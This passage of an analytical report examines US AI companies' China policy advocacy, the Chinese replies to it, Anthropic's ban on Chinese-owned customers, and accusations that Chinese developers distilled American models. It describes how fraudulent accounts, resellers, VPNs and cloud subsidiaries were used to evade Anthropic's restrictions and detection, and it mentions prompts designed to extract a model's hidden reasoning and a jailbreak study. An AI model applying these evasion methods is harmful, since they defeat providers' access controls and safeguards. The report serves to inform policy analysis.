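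ITI said its members were aligned, but a trade group's letter may not reflect what each member wants. OpenAI had wanted China kept in the diffusion rule's most restricted tier. In September 2026, it and Google still belonged to a group that was fighting three bills that would add new restrictions. Microsoft's and Meta's positions on the bills are unclear. A Chinese reader would be mistaken to assume that Anthropic's view is the industry's.

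### The rule changes

The main decisions since the campaign began went in both directions.

| Date | Decision | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| January 13, 2025 | The Biden administration announces the AI diffusion rule | Supported the approach and suggested changes |
| April to July 2025 | The Trump administration restricts the H20, then agrees to let sales resume | Had asked for a ban |
| December 8, 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers | Had testified against it six days before |
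| January 15, 2026 | A BIS rule moves the H200 to case-by-case review | Amodei attacked the sales at Davos |
| November 16, 2026 | A BIS rule restricts the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad | Had asked for limits on remote access |

The January 2026 rule was stricter than the Davos remark suggests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial only for chips below both 21,000 TPP and a limit on memory speed. An exporter must show that its sales will not delay American customers' orders. For any given chip, it may ship at most half as many to China and Macau as to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned data centers in other countries.

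The November rule dealt with Chinese companies renting computing power abroad. A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia's best chips can pay a data center in Malaysia to run its training there. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. ChinaTalk estimates two-fifths.

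Under the new rule, exporters need a license to supply any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, at roughly 16,000 TPP each, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Frontier training takes at least thousands of chips. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. It formally repeals the diffusion rule, which the government had never enforced.

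In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, former White House official Chris McGuire explains the rule's largest remaining gap. The limit on renting does not apply inside the United States, so Chinese companies could move their work from Malaysia to data centers in Virginia. Two weeks after the rule came out, Amodei published a proposal to stop remote access from China to data centers and block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

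### Whether any change can be traced to a company

The H20 restriction of April 2025 and the remote-access rule of November 2026 both matched Anthropic's requests, but each has other explanations. Good evidence of influence would be an official crediting a company's advice, or a rule containing an idea that only the company had proposed, and neither is apparent for Anthropic.

The Trump administration was already receptive when Anthropic pushed for restrictions on the H20 chip. Howard Lutnick, then Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, backed stronger controls on the day Amodei's essay appeared, according to McKay's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek's Advances "Expected"*. The administration dropped the H20 restriction within months, although Anthropic's view had not changed.

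The November rule has several more likely causes than Chhabra's testimony a year earlier. The diffusion rule had already tried to limit rented computing, and the January 2026 rule made exporters list remote users based in China. *The Jensen Huang Saga Has Reinvigorated Washington’s China Hawks*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, describes lawmakers and Commerce Department staff who had long wanted to close the gap in controls on rented computing. Days before the rule appeared, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is an unusual thing for an agency to say about a rule it issued. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, suspects that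 the scandal led the administration to issue a regulation that had stalled internally.

Anthropic was also poorly placed to influence this administration. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on the company's latest models, and a senior official blamed its "recklessness" in responding to concerns about one of them (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Officials who disliked Anthropic could still agree with it, but they are unlikely to have tightened chip rules to please it. Some of Anthropic's evidence originally came from the government. Chhabra's source for the gap in chip production was congressional testimony by Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS.

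The case that Nvidia influenced policy is stronger. Huang lobbied Trump directly for fewer rules and more access to China. When BIS opened the way for H200 sales to China, Kessler said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is close to Nvidia's own argument. But the Wall Street Journal reports that the administration softened its China policy after Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, on which American industry depends. That pressure may have influenced the H200 decision more than anything either company said.

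Anthropic's support probably matters most in Congress. The three chip bills cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee with substantial support from both parties, so they did not depend on the company. But when a trade group tells legislators that the technology industry opposes a bill, the bill's sponsors benefit from having one leading developer on their side, especially one that spends heavily on the chips the bill covers.

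### Chinese replies

Beijing directed its response to the November rule at Washington. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the rule "economic coercion" and accused the United States of interfering in China's trade with other countries, according to dpa. He promised unspecified measures to defend China's interests. In dpa's account, he did not mention Anthropic or any other company that had asked for such limits. A source at a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that developers there feared the US government might ban Chinese open models.

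This is what one would expect if Chinese officials see the controls as state policy and the companies as minor participants. The companies' words could still have had an effect. In January 2026, when Washington was loosening the rules, a Chinese company had to decide whether to plan around the H200 or Huawei's chips. The White House adviser David Sacks was already saying that China was rejecting the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Beijing had its own reasons for wanting Chinese chips to succeed, and Chinese companies had already seen with the H20 how quickly American permission could change. Amodei's remark at Davos, coming from the American developer best known for its caution, gave them one more reason to expect the supply to be cut off again.

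## Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies

On September 4, 2025, Anthropic announced that it would stop selling its Claude models to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. American law did not require this, and Anthropic expected to lose revenue as a result.

### The ownership rule

Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited the use of Claude in certain regions, including China. According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), companies from those regions had kept using it, for example through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The update bars any organization whose ownership makes it subject to control from those regions, wherever it operates. That includes any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions.

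China is the only country Anthropic named in the announcement. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* lists the others. It adds that the rule took effect immediately and applies to customers who use Claude through a cloud provider.

Suppose a technology group in Hangzhou owns all of a subsidiary in Singapore. Before September 2025, the subsidiary could buy Claude because its address was outside the restricted regions. Under the new rule it cannot, even if it employs only Singaporeans and sends nothing to Hangzhou. If the group sold 60% of the subsidiary to a Japanese investor, it would no longer be the majority owner. Anthropic might still refuse to serve the subsidiary, because the rule also covers other forms of control that the group could keep, such as special voting shares.

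Indirect ownership is harder to judge. If a Chinese group owns 60% of a Dutch holding company that owns 70% of a Singapore firm, multiplying the stakes gives 42%, less than half. But the group controls the firm through the holding company, so the broader wording about control would probably cover it. Anthropic did not specify how it would count indirect stakes.

Anthropic's main stated reason was that companies under Chinese control may be legally required to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and would struggle to resist wherever they operated and whatever their staff wanted. Under that pressure, they could use Claude to build things that ended up serving the Chinese military. Anthropic also feared that they would use distillation (training one model on another's outputs) to improve their own models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United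 States and allied countries.

Like OpenAI's argument against DeepSeek, this one rests on what a company could be compelled to do, so a Chinese-owned company cannot rebut it by behaving well. Anthropic gave no example of a subsidiary that had passed Claude's work to the military, though it would have had good reasons to keep such a case confidential.

Anthropic also tied the rule to safety. It wrote that the safety and security of AI development require a collective commitment to prevent misuse by "authoritarian adversaries", and that responsible companies should make sure the technology serves "US and allied strategic interests". Someone in Beijing who read this and then opened one of Anthropic's system cards could reasonably wonder whether the company's idea of safety included the safety of people in China.

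### What the lost revenue is evidence of

An unnamed Anthropic executive gave the first estimate of the cost, telling the Financial Times that the effect on revenue would be in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The executive also expected some of the business to go to competitors.

In February 2026, Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic had chosen to forgo "several hundred million dollars in revenue" to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That sounds higher than the executive's estimate, but neither Amodei nor the executive said what period their figure covered or how it was calculated. Amodei also described the customers more narrowly than the rule does, since it applies to Chinese-owned companies whether or not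 they have any particular link to the Party.

Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who had spent 15 years at international firms in China, told AFP that the ban's immediate commercial impact might be modest, because American providers already faced barriers in the Chinese market and many Chinese groups preferred local models (carried by TRT World as *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns*). Anthropic could afford the loss, having just raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion.

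Giving up revenue is stronger evidence of commitment than a speech, even when the company can afford the loss. Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic is committed, meaning that it would give up substantial revenue to keep Claude from Chinese companies. Nearly any American developer might criticize Beijing in a speech, so suppose a committed company would do so with 90% probability and an uncommitted one with 80%. Hearing the speech would raise the analyst's estimate only to 53%. If a committed company would ban sales to Chinese companies with 60% probability and an uncommitted one with 10%, seeing the ban would raise the estimate from 50% to 86%. These numbers are invented, but the ban is better evidence whenever uncommitted companies are much less likely than committed ones to impose it.

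The ban cost Anthropic revenue, which shows that the company was willing to give up Chinese customers but shows little else. Anthropic might have acted because it feared the Chinese military, wanted to protect its models from copying, or wanted to be on good terms with Washington, and the size of the loss does not help determine which. When the Pentagon was threatening to stop using Claude and to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Amodei cited the lost revenue as part of his case that the company had defended America's lead in AI.

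The ban also doesn't reassure anyone in Beijing, although it is a costly signal. Kydd's trustworthy players take risks to cooperate, whereas Anthropic gave up revenue to cooperate less. The ban makes Anthropic's hostile statements, including its calls for chip controls, more believable because it shows that the company will lose money over the same concern. The ban is an installment cost, a term CSET borrowed from Quek, because Anthropic forgoes new sales for as long as it keeps the rule, which it could drop at any time by rewriting its terms of service.

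In his statement to the Pentagon, Amodei also risked Anthropic's government contracts by refusing to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will defy its own government, but the limits offer China little protection. Amodei wrote that Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence work, and he objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current AI is too unreliable to run them and proper safeguards do not exist. He also wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defense.

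### OpenAI's and Google's restrictions by location

Cook said the ban would raise the question of whether other companies should do the same. Ten months later, OpenAI and Google had not done so. Both confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026). All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms that Washington accuses of ties to the Chinese military. The sales are legal, and Alibaba is disputing its listing in an American court.

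OpenAI blocks direct access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. OpenAI said "we don't think nationality alone should decide access", according to The News' *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*. In June 2026, it cut off users connected to Alibaba on suspicion of distillation and informed the American authorities, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026). Google offers its services in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation.

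So the Hangzhou group's Singapore subsidiary could buy from OpenAI or Google but not from Anthropic. OpenAI would cut the subsidiary off for something it did, while Anthropic refuses it because of who owns it. OpenAI's approach gives a Chinese company a reason to behave well that Anthropic's does not. In its defense, Anthropic can point out that a developer rarely sees what happens to the code or analysis its model produces, so it may not discover misuse until long after the sale.

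OpenAI's conduct is also milder than its rhetoric. In March 2025 it wanted China shut out of what it called democratic AI, and warned that Chinese law gives the state power over DeepSeek. Alibaba is subject to the same laws, yet OpenAI was serving an Alibaba subsidiary in 2026. Chinese readers who notice this might reasonably give OpenAI's language less weight than Anthropic's. They would have no reason to see the sales as goodwill, since OpenAI earns money from them.

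The difference between the policies also affects whether anyone in China can check a safety disclosure. As Shoker and colleagues noted, outsiders need access to a model to verify its system card. A researcher at a Chinese company's Singapore office who doubted one of OpenAI's published results might be able to test it on the model, but could not test Claude without breaking Anthropic's terms. Anthropic did not announce an exception for safety testing, which would have allowed such checks.

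### The reply in Science and Technology Daily

The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily responded nine days after the announcement in a new column meant to correct foreign misconceptions. In *Anthropic's Ban Fails to Curb China's Booming AI Industry*, Liang and Hu (2025) called the announcement ideologically charged and denied, without offering evidence, that foreign companies were using American technology to serve their militaries. They were not surprised by the ban and attributed it to either "corporate self-awareness" or "underlying political forces."

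Liang and Hu spent most of the column arguing that the ban would hurt Anthropic more than China. They wrote that serious Chinese companies would not stake their future on American AI when they had domestic models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, and that Anthropic was giving up experience in a huge market as well as hundreds of millions of dollars. Part of their evidence was a Reddit thread, which is a poor guide to an industry's prospects. They also used Nvidia's "tall tales" gibe about chip smuggling to argue against the ban.

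Liang and Hu treat Anthropic as one more American technology company joining a campaign to suppress China, and they do not mention its safety research or published tests. This suggests that the safety work had given little reassurance for the ban to undo, at least at this newspaper. If they had written that the ban made them doubt that work, the column would be evidence that advocacy had undone some reassurance. However, the column was written in English for foreign readers, so it may not reflect what Chinese officials say to one another.

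### Yao Shunyu's resignation

The announcement also cost Anthropic a researcher. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and then at Stanford, joined the company in October 2024 and resigned on September 19, 2025, two weeks after the announcement. He started at Google DeepMind ten days later. (Tencent employs a different AI researcher of the same name, as Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics)* (2026) notes.)

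Yao wrote in *My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025) that about 40% of his decision to leave Anthropic came from strong disagreement with its "anti-china statements", especially a then-recent announcement that called China an adversarial nation. He did not explain the remaining 60% because most of it involved confidential information. He believed most people at Anthropic would also disagree with the statement, and he still recommended the company to physicists who wanted to move into AI.

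Yao objected to Anthropic's wording and did not mention the sales rule. Anthropic could have announced the same 50% threshold, and given the same legal reasons, without the phrase "adversarial nations like China". The phrase, which had no effect on who could use Claude, helped drive away someone who had worked on the models. One resignation, mostly for unexplained reasons, is weak evidence of how Beijing saw the announcement, but it shows that such language can offend people who know the company well and admire its work.

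### Evasion and enforcement in 2026

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that employees of large Chinese companies were still using Claude. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* summarizes how they got access. Ant, the financial technology group, gave its staff corporate accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions, which they reached through virtual private networks that hid their location. Other companies bought access through Microsoft's Azure cloud. All of these methods broke Anthropic's terms, though reportedly not American or Chinese law.

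The cloud purchases support Anthropic's case against relying on location. According to The Insider's *FT*, a Russian summary of the investigation, a company could buy access for a Singapore entity and let employees in mainland China use it through the internal network. A restriction based on the customer's address would not prevent that, and Google acknowledged that geographic limits are not enough. But these reports describe engineers who wanted a good programming tool, and contain no evidence that Ant or ByteDance used Claude for military work. They also undermine Liang and Hu's claim that leading Chinese companies had moved on from American AI, since ByteDance would be unlikely to pay for subscriptions its engineers did not want.

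Anthropic responded with more detection, checking the time zones of users' computers, targeting "transfer stations" that relay requests through accounts abroad, and reportedly asking users of suspicious accounts for government identification. By November, it had also blocked people traveling in China and Hong Kong, according to Gestión's *Anthropic excluye a inversionistas de China y Hong Kong*. A traveler's location doesn't show who owns their employer, so this measure enforces the older regional restriction and will also block people the ownership rule was never meant to exclude.

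As a security measure, the rule probably works best against companies that follow contracts. A Chinese group that wants to build Claude into a product needs stable access and an account in its own name, and Anthropic can deny it both, but an intelligence service can use false identities. Anthropic says that in September 2025, the month it announced the rule, it found that a hacking group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 targets. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) points out that this is the company's own attribution. If it is correct, users of the most dangerous kind got in despite the existing regional ban. Operators who train rival models through fake accounts can also evade the rule more easily than ordinary customers can.

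The evasion makes the signal harder to interpret, because some of the customers Anthropic gave up were apparently still paying through personal subscriptions or cloud accounts. Its net loss may therefore be smaller than Amodei's figure. A cynic could say the company got the credit in Washington and kept part of the money. Closing paying accounts answers that charge better than repeating the figure, because each closure gives up revenue Anthropic was receiving. Anthropic's candor also helps. According to Zhou, the company acknowledged in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed in October 2026, that its compliance measures have not always been effective and that outsiders have circumvented its controls.

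The prospectus also warns investors that future American rules could stop Anthropic from serving customers linked to China. If the government made the ban compulsory for every developer, enforcement might improve, because cloud providers and competitors would have to follow it too. Anthropic's refusal would then be weaker evidence of its intentions, since even a company that wanted Chinese customers would have to refuse them.

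## Accusations that Chinese developers distilled American models

Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies partly because of distillation. OpenAI had already suspected DeepSeek of it in early 2025. By September 2026, three American security agencies were accusing six Chinese companies of distillation, and some of their evidence closely matched what Anthropic had published seven months earlier.

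### How distillation works

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. Suppose a developer's model keeps writing programs that crash when they receive an empty list. The developer could use a stronger model to fix this:

1. Write 10,000 programming tasks in which a list may be empty.
2. Send them to the teacher and ask for a working program and the reasoning behind it.
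3. Run the programs and discard those that fail, leaving perhaps 8,000 good answers.
4. Train the student to predict each good answer word by word. If the teacher's next word is "empty" and the student gives that word a probability of 20%, training adjusts the student's parameters to raise the figure.
5. Test the student on new tasks.

If distillation works, the student model checks for empty lists without further help from the teacher model. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, a former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals to teams short of computing power because they can pay for one expensive query and reuse the answer many times.

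The teacher model can also score the student model's answers. The student generates several answers to each task, and training makes it more likely to generate answers like those that scored well.

Reasoning is often more useful to a student model than an answer alone, because it shows a method that works on other problems. Some developers therefore hide their models' full reasoning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning.

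A student model learns only from the answers it sees, so distillation is best at passing on particular skills. It does not give the student's developer the teacher's parameters and is a poor substitute for pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings said that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, the later stage that refines a model for specific tasks. Even the White House conceded in an April 2026 memo that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

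### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

OpenAI began raising its concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1. On February 12, 2026, it sent the House Select Committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers, according to Taipei Times (2026). The News reports that OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees using third-party routers to hide the source of their requests. OpenAI also said employees had written code to automatically collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.

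The memo offered more than OpenAI had in March 2025, when it called DeepSeek state-controlled without giving a source. It described conduct that DeepSeek could in principle deny or explain. But OpenAI still framed the complaint the same way. In congressional testimony, Mahmood gives the memo's subject as "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI".

Eleven days later, Anthropic published a much more detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

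| Company | Exchanges | What it sought from Claude | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
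| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions | Metadata traced to specific researchers |

MiniMax accounted for roughly four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, which had dominated the American debate, accounted for less than 1%. Anthropic did not say what period the exchanges covered.

The campaigns averaged under 700 exchanges per account, so a single account need not have looked unusual. Anthropic wrote that the pattern across accounts revealed the campaigns. Its example was a harmless-looking prompt asking for careful data analysis, and it said that variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The Chinese companies reached Claude through resellers, one of which had a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those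 of other customers.

Two of Anthropic's allegations are especially damaging if true. Anthropic says DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which is a way to recover something like Claude's hidden reasoning. It also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

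Anthropic also described distillation as a safety problem, because the copies were unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The argument is more convincing for cyberattacks, because coding skill transfers well and an attacker can use it. But if Claude refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, the copy has no answer to learn from, so that knowledge would have to come from elsewhere in its training.

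### What outsiders could check

Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but its post only gives its conclusions and describes the kinds of evidence behind them. The post contains no account records, internet addresses or logs that a reader could examine. Anthropic gave technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and "relevant authorities". It had some good reasons not to publish more, since revealing its detection methods would help people evade them and its records contain customers' data.

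The accusation has three parts, and the evidence for them is uneven. Anthropic could see the accounts and traffic on its own servers, so it is well placed to know that someone was collecting outputs in bulk. Linking that traffic to a named company takes more inference, though Anthropic claimed high confidence and said that industry partners had seen some of the same actors. Anthropic could not observe how much the outputs improved the Chinese models, because the training happened on other companies' computers.

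The Jamestown Foundation describes a study, led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, that used jailbreaks to test whether Chinese models would reveal a foreign origin. Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek's V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. These answers are some evidence of distillation, but the internet contains a lot of text written by chatbots, and a model can pick up another model's name from it without anyone querying the original. The test also cannot show whether a developer used fake accounts.

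Sources in later reporting disagree about how much distillation mattered. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor among several, along with engineering and algorithms. Moonshot denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. But a person familiar with Z.AI, also called Zhipu, said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had helped delay the company's next flagship model (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). If that anonymous account is right, at least one leading Chinese developer had come to depend on distillation.

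### The argument for chip controls

Anthropic used its findings to support the export controls it was already lobbying for. It argued that Chinese developers' rapid progress did not prove the controls had failed, as some had claimed, because that progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, and large-scale extraction itself requires advanced chips.

The first claim may be partly right, but it does not show that the controls work. If Chinese developers can catch up with fewer chips by buying answers from Claude, chip controls are less effective than their supporters hoped. The second claim is true of training the student model but not of collecting the answers, because computers belonging to Anthropic or its cloud partners produce them. Chan's distinction offers a better argument for the controls. A developer that wants a new flagship model still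 has to pretrain it, and controls on computing power affect pretraining whether or not the developer distills.

Shoker and colleagues included sharing incident reports among the measures they thought could build confidence between states. Anthropic's post resembled such a report and gave useful detail about how the resellers operated. But a Chinese reader would also learn from it that Anthropic wanted China to have fewer chips and had passed its evidence to the authorities.

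### How the claim became a government accusation

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract capabilities from American models, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The State Department then asked its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments. TechRadar reports that its cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had named. In a June letter to the Senate, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global (2026).

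The dispute sharpened on July 16, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Moonshot said that only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were better than K3 overall (Quartz, 2026). On July 22, Kratsios wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. He added that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*.

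MeriTalk reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had claimed a day earlier that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. On July 23, he threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list that restricts exports of American goods and technology to the organizations on it. He limited the threat to "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks that cross the line into IP theft".

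OpenAI was more cautious than the government that week. Co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT systems, and called distillation "definitely a technical issue", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). On July 23, British and American government testers reported that K3's cyber capabilities were significantly below those of other frontier models. So Moonshot had not copied all of the abilities that most worried security officials, whatever it took from Fable. OpenAI later linked people associated with Moonshot to an attempt to extract protected reasoning.

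On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory in which they accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) since late 2024. Anthropic had named three of the companies in February, and the agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

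The advisory went well beyond Anthropic's post in listing which American models each company had allegedly used. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the advisory alleged that Moonshot trained K3 on data from Fable 5, that Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and that MiniMax tried to convince Anthropic's coding tool that it was a MiniMax product.

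The agencies may have had their own intelligence, but some of their examples match Anthropic's, including the prompts asking a model to imagine its reasoning and MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours. For those episodes, the advisory probably repeats the evidence in Anthropic's post rather than independently confirming it.

The agencies also argued that DeepSeek's widely cited $5.6 million training cost for V3 was misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. The dates weaken this argument. In SecureWorld's summary, the models DeepSeek targeted include GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, months after the original V3 and R1, so its outputs could only have helped later versions. The argument about the $5.6 million figure depends on how much data DeepSeek had collected by the end of 2024, and most of the models on the list provide no evidence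 of that.

The agencies wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker and more defensible claim than state control. SecureWorld points out that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the state had ordered or coordinated the campaigns.

The agencies made one recommendation that could make safety disclosures harder to check. They advised American companies to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers of any changes, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Safety testers, like distillers, may send thousands of similar prompts. A Chinese researcher who did so to check a system card, without an arrangement with the developer, could not be sure that the answers came from the model as the public uses it.

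Of all the companies' claims about China so far, this one has most clearly influenced government action. The government used facts that only the companies could have observed, and the first Chinese developers its officials named were the ones Anthropic had named. But the government had not imposed the sanctions by mid-October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that the government had not put any developer of Chinese open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation.

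### The Commerce Ministry's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce had first responded on July 27, after the accusations against Moonshot. It argued that Chinese models followed American ones too quickly to be copies (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026, in translation). The argument has some merit. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card on June 9, five weeks before K3's release, and Moonshot could hardly have pretrained a model of 2.8 trillion parameters in that time. But five weeks might be enough to use Fable's answers in post-training, and MiniMax allegedly needed only a day to start collecting from a new model.

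The ministry's longer reply came on September 9, the day after the advisory. It began by calling the accusation "baseless and without legal basis", according to a full translation in the National Law Review. "Baseless" is too strong, since the agencies had made specific claims about specific models, even if outsiders could not test them. The legal objection is more persuasive. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Still, creating false accounts to get around a supplier's rules could be wrongful even where distillation is lawful.

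The ministry next argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and that it helps poorer countries gain access to AI. Nobody in this dispute denies the first claim. Anthropic wrote in February that the technique is legitimate and that frontier developers routinely distill their own models, and Kratsios made a similar concession in July. The ministry did not respond to the allegations of fraudulent accounts, resellers and hidden identities, which the Americans say make these campaigns different from legitimate distillation.

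The ministry then accused Washington of a double standard. It argued that China shares its open models with the world and that American companies' own reports show they extensively distill those models, but it named no company or report. Even if the ministry is right, a developer that publishes its model's weights usually expects others to build on them, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing systems.

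The ministry's charge that bears most directly on the companies is that Washington, by issuing the advisory through security agencies, "ties the interests of individual companies and capital to national security". The ministry also complained that some American AI companies abuse their competitive advantage by putting "broad geographical restrictions and other unfair terms" in their user agreements, and that the advisory appeared to endorse those terms. The ministry did not name Anthropic, but Anthropic's rule against Chinese-owned customers fits the description.

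This argument has merit. Anthropic called the accounts fraudulent because they violated its terms of service and regional restrictions, which it wrote itself. When the NSA helps enforce rules that shut out Chinese developers altogether, a reader in Beijing could reasonably conclude that the company's commercial interests and American security policy have merged. But governments commonly protect domestic companies from fraud and theft, and police can warn shops about counterfeit money without becoming servants of private capital. The ministry itself used state power on behalf of Chinese companies when it threatened countermeasures.

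Finally, the ministry tied the advisory to a wider American effort to keep a monopoly on computing power and stop the rest of humanity from sharing in AI. The claim about humanity is exaggerated, but Anthropic had already linked distillation to chips in February, in the post that first named three of the companies.

The ministry ended its reply by saying that China remained willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" in the AI dialogue the two presidents had agreed on, but would take countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The foreign ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, was milder on the same day. She said she had not read the reports and called for more cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The accusation plainly angered officials but did not make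 them withdraw from talks.

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, connected the dispute with safety. It reported experts' worry that if governments restrict exchanges over models and testing, mistrust will damage safety evaluation too. The article was in English and supported an argument against American restrictions, so it is weak evidence of what officials privately fear. But it shows that Chinese commentators could cite safety testing as a reason to cooperate even during a dispute over theft.

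### What the Chinese documents show

In November 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. The review is the best public evidence on the subject because many of these documents come from the people doing the distilling.

In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with another OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan described training a small model on GPT-4o's plans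 for coordinating AI agents.

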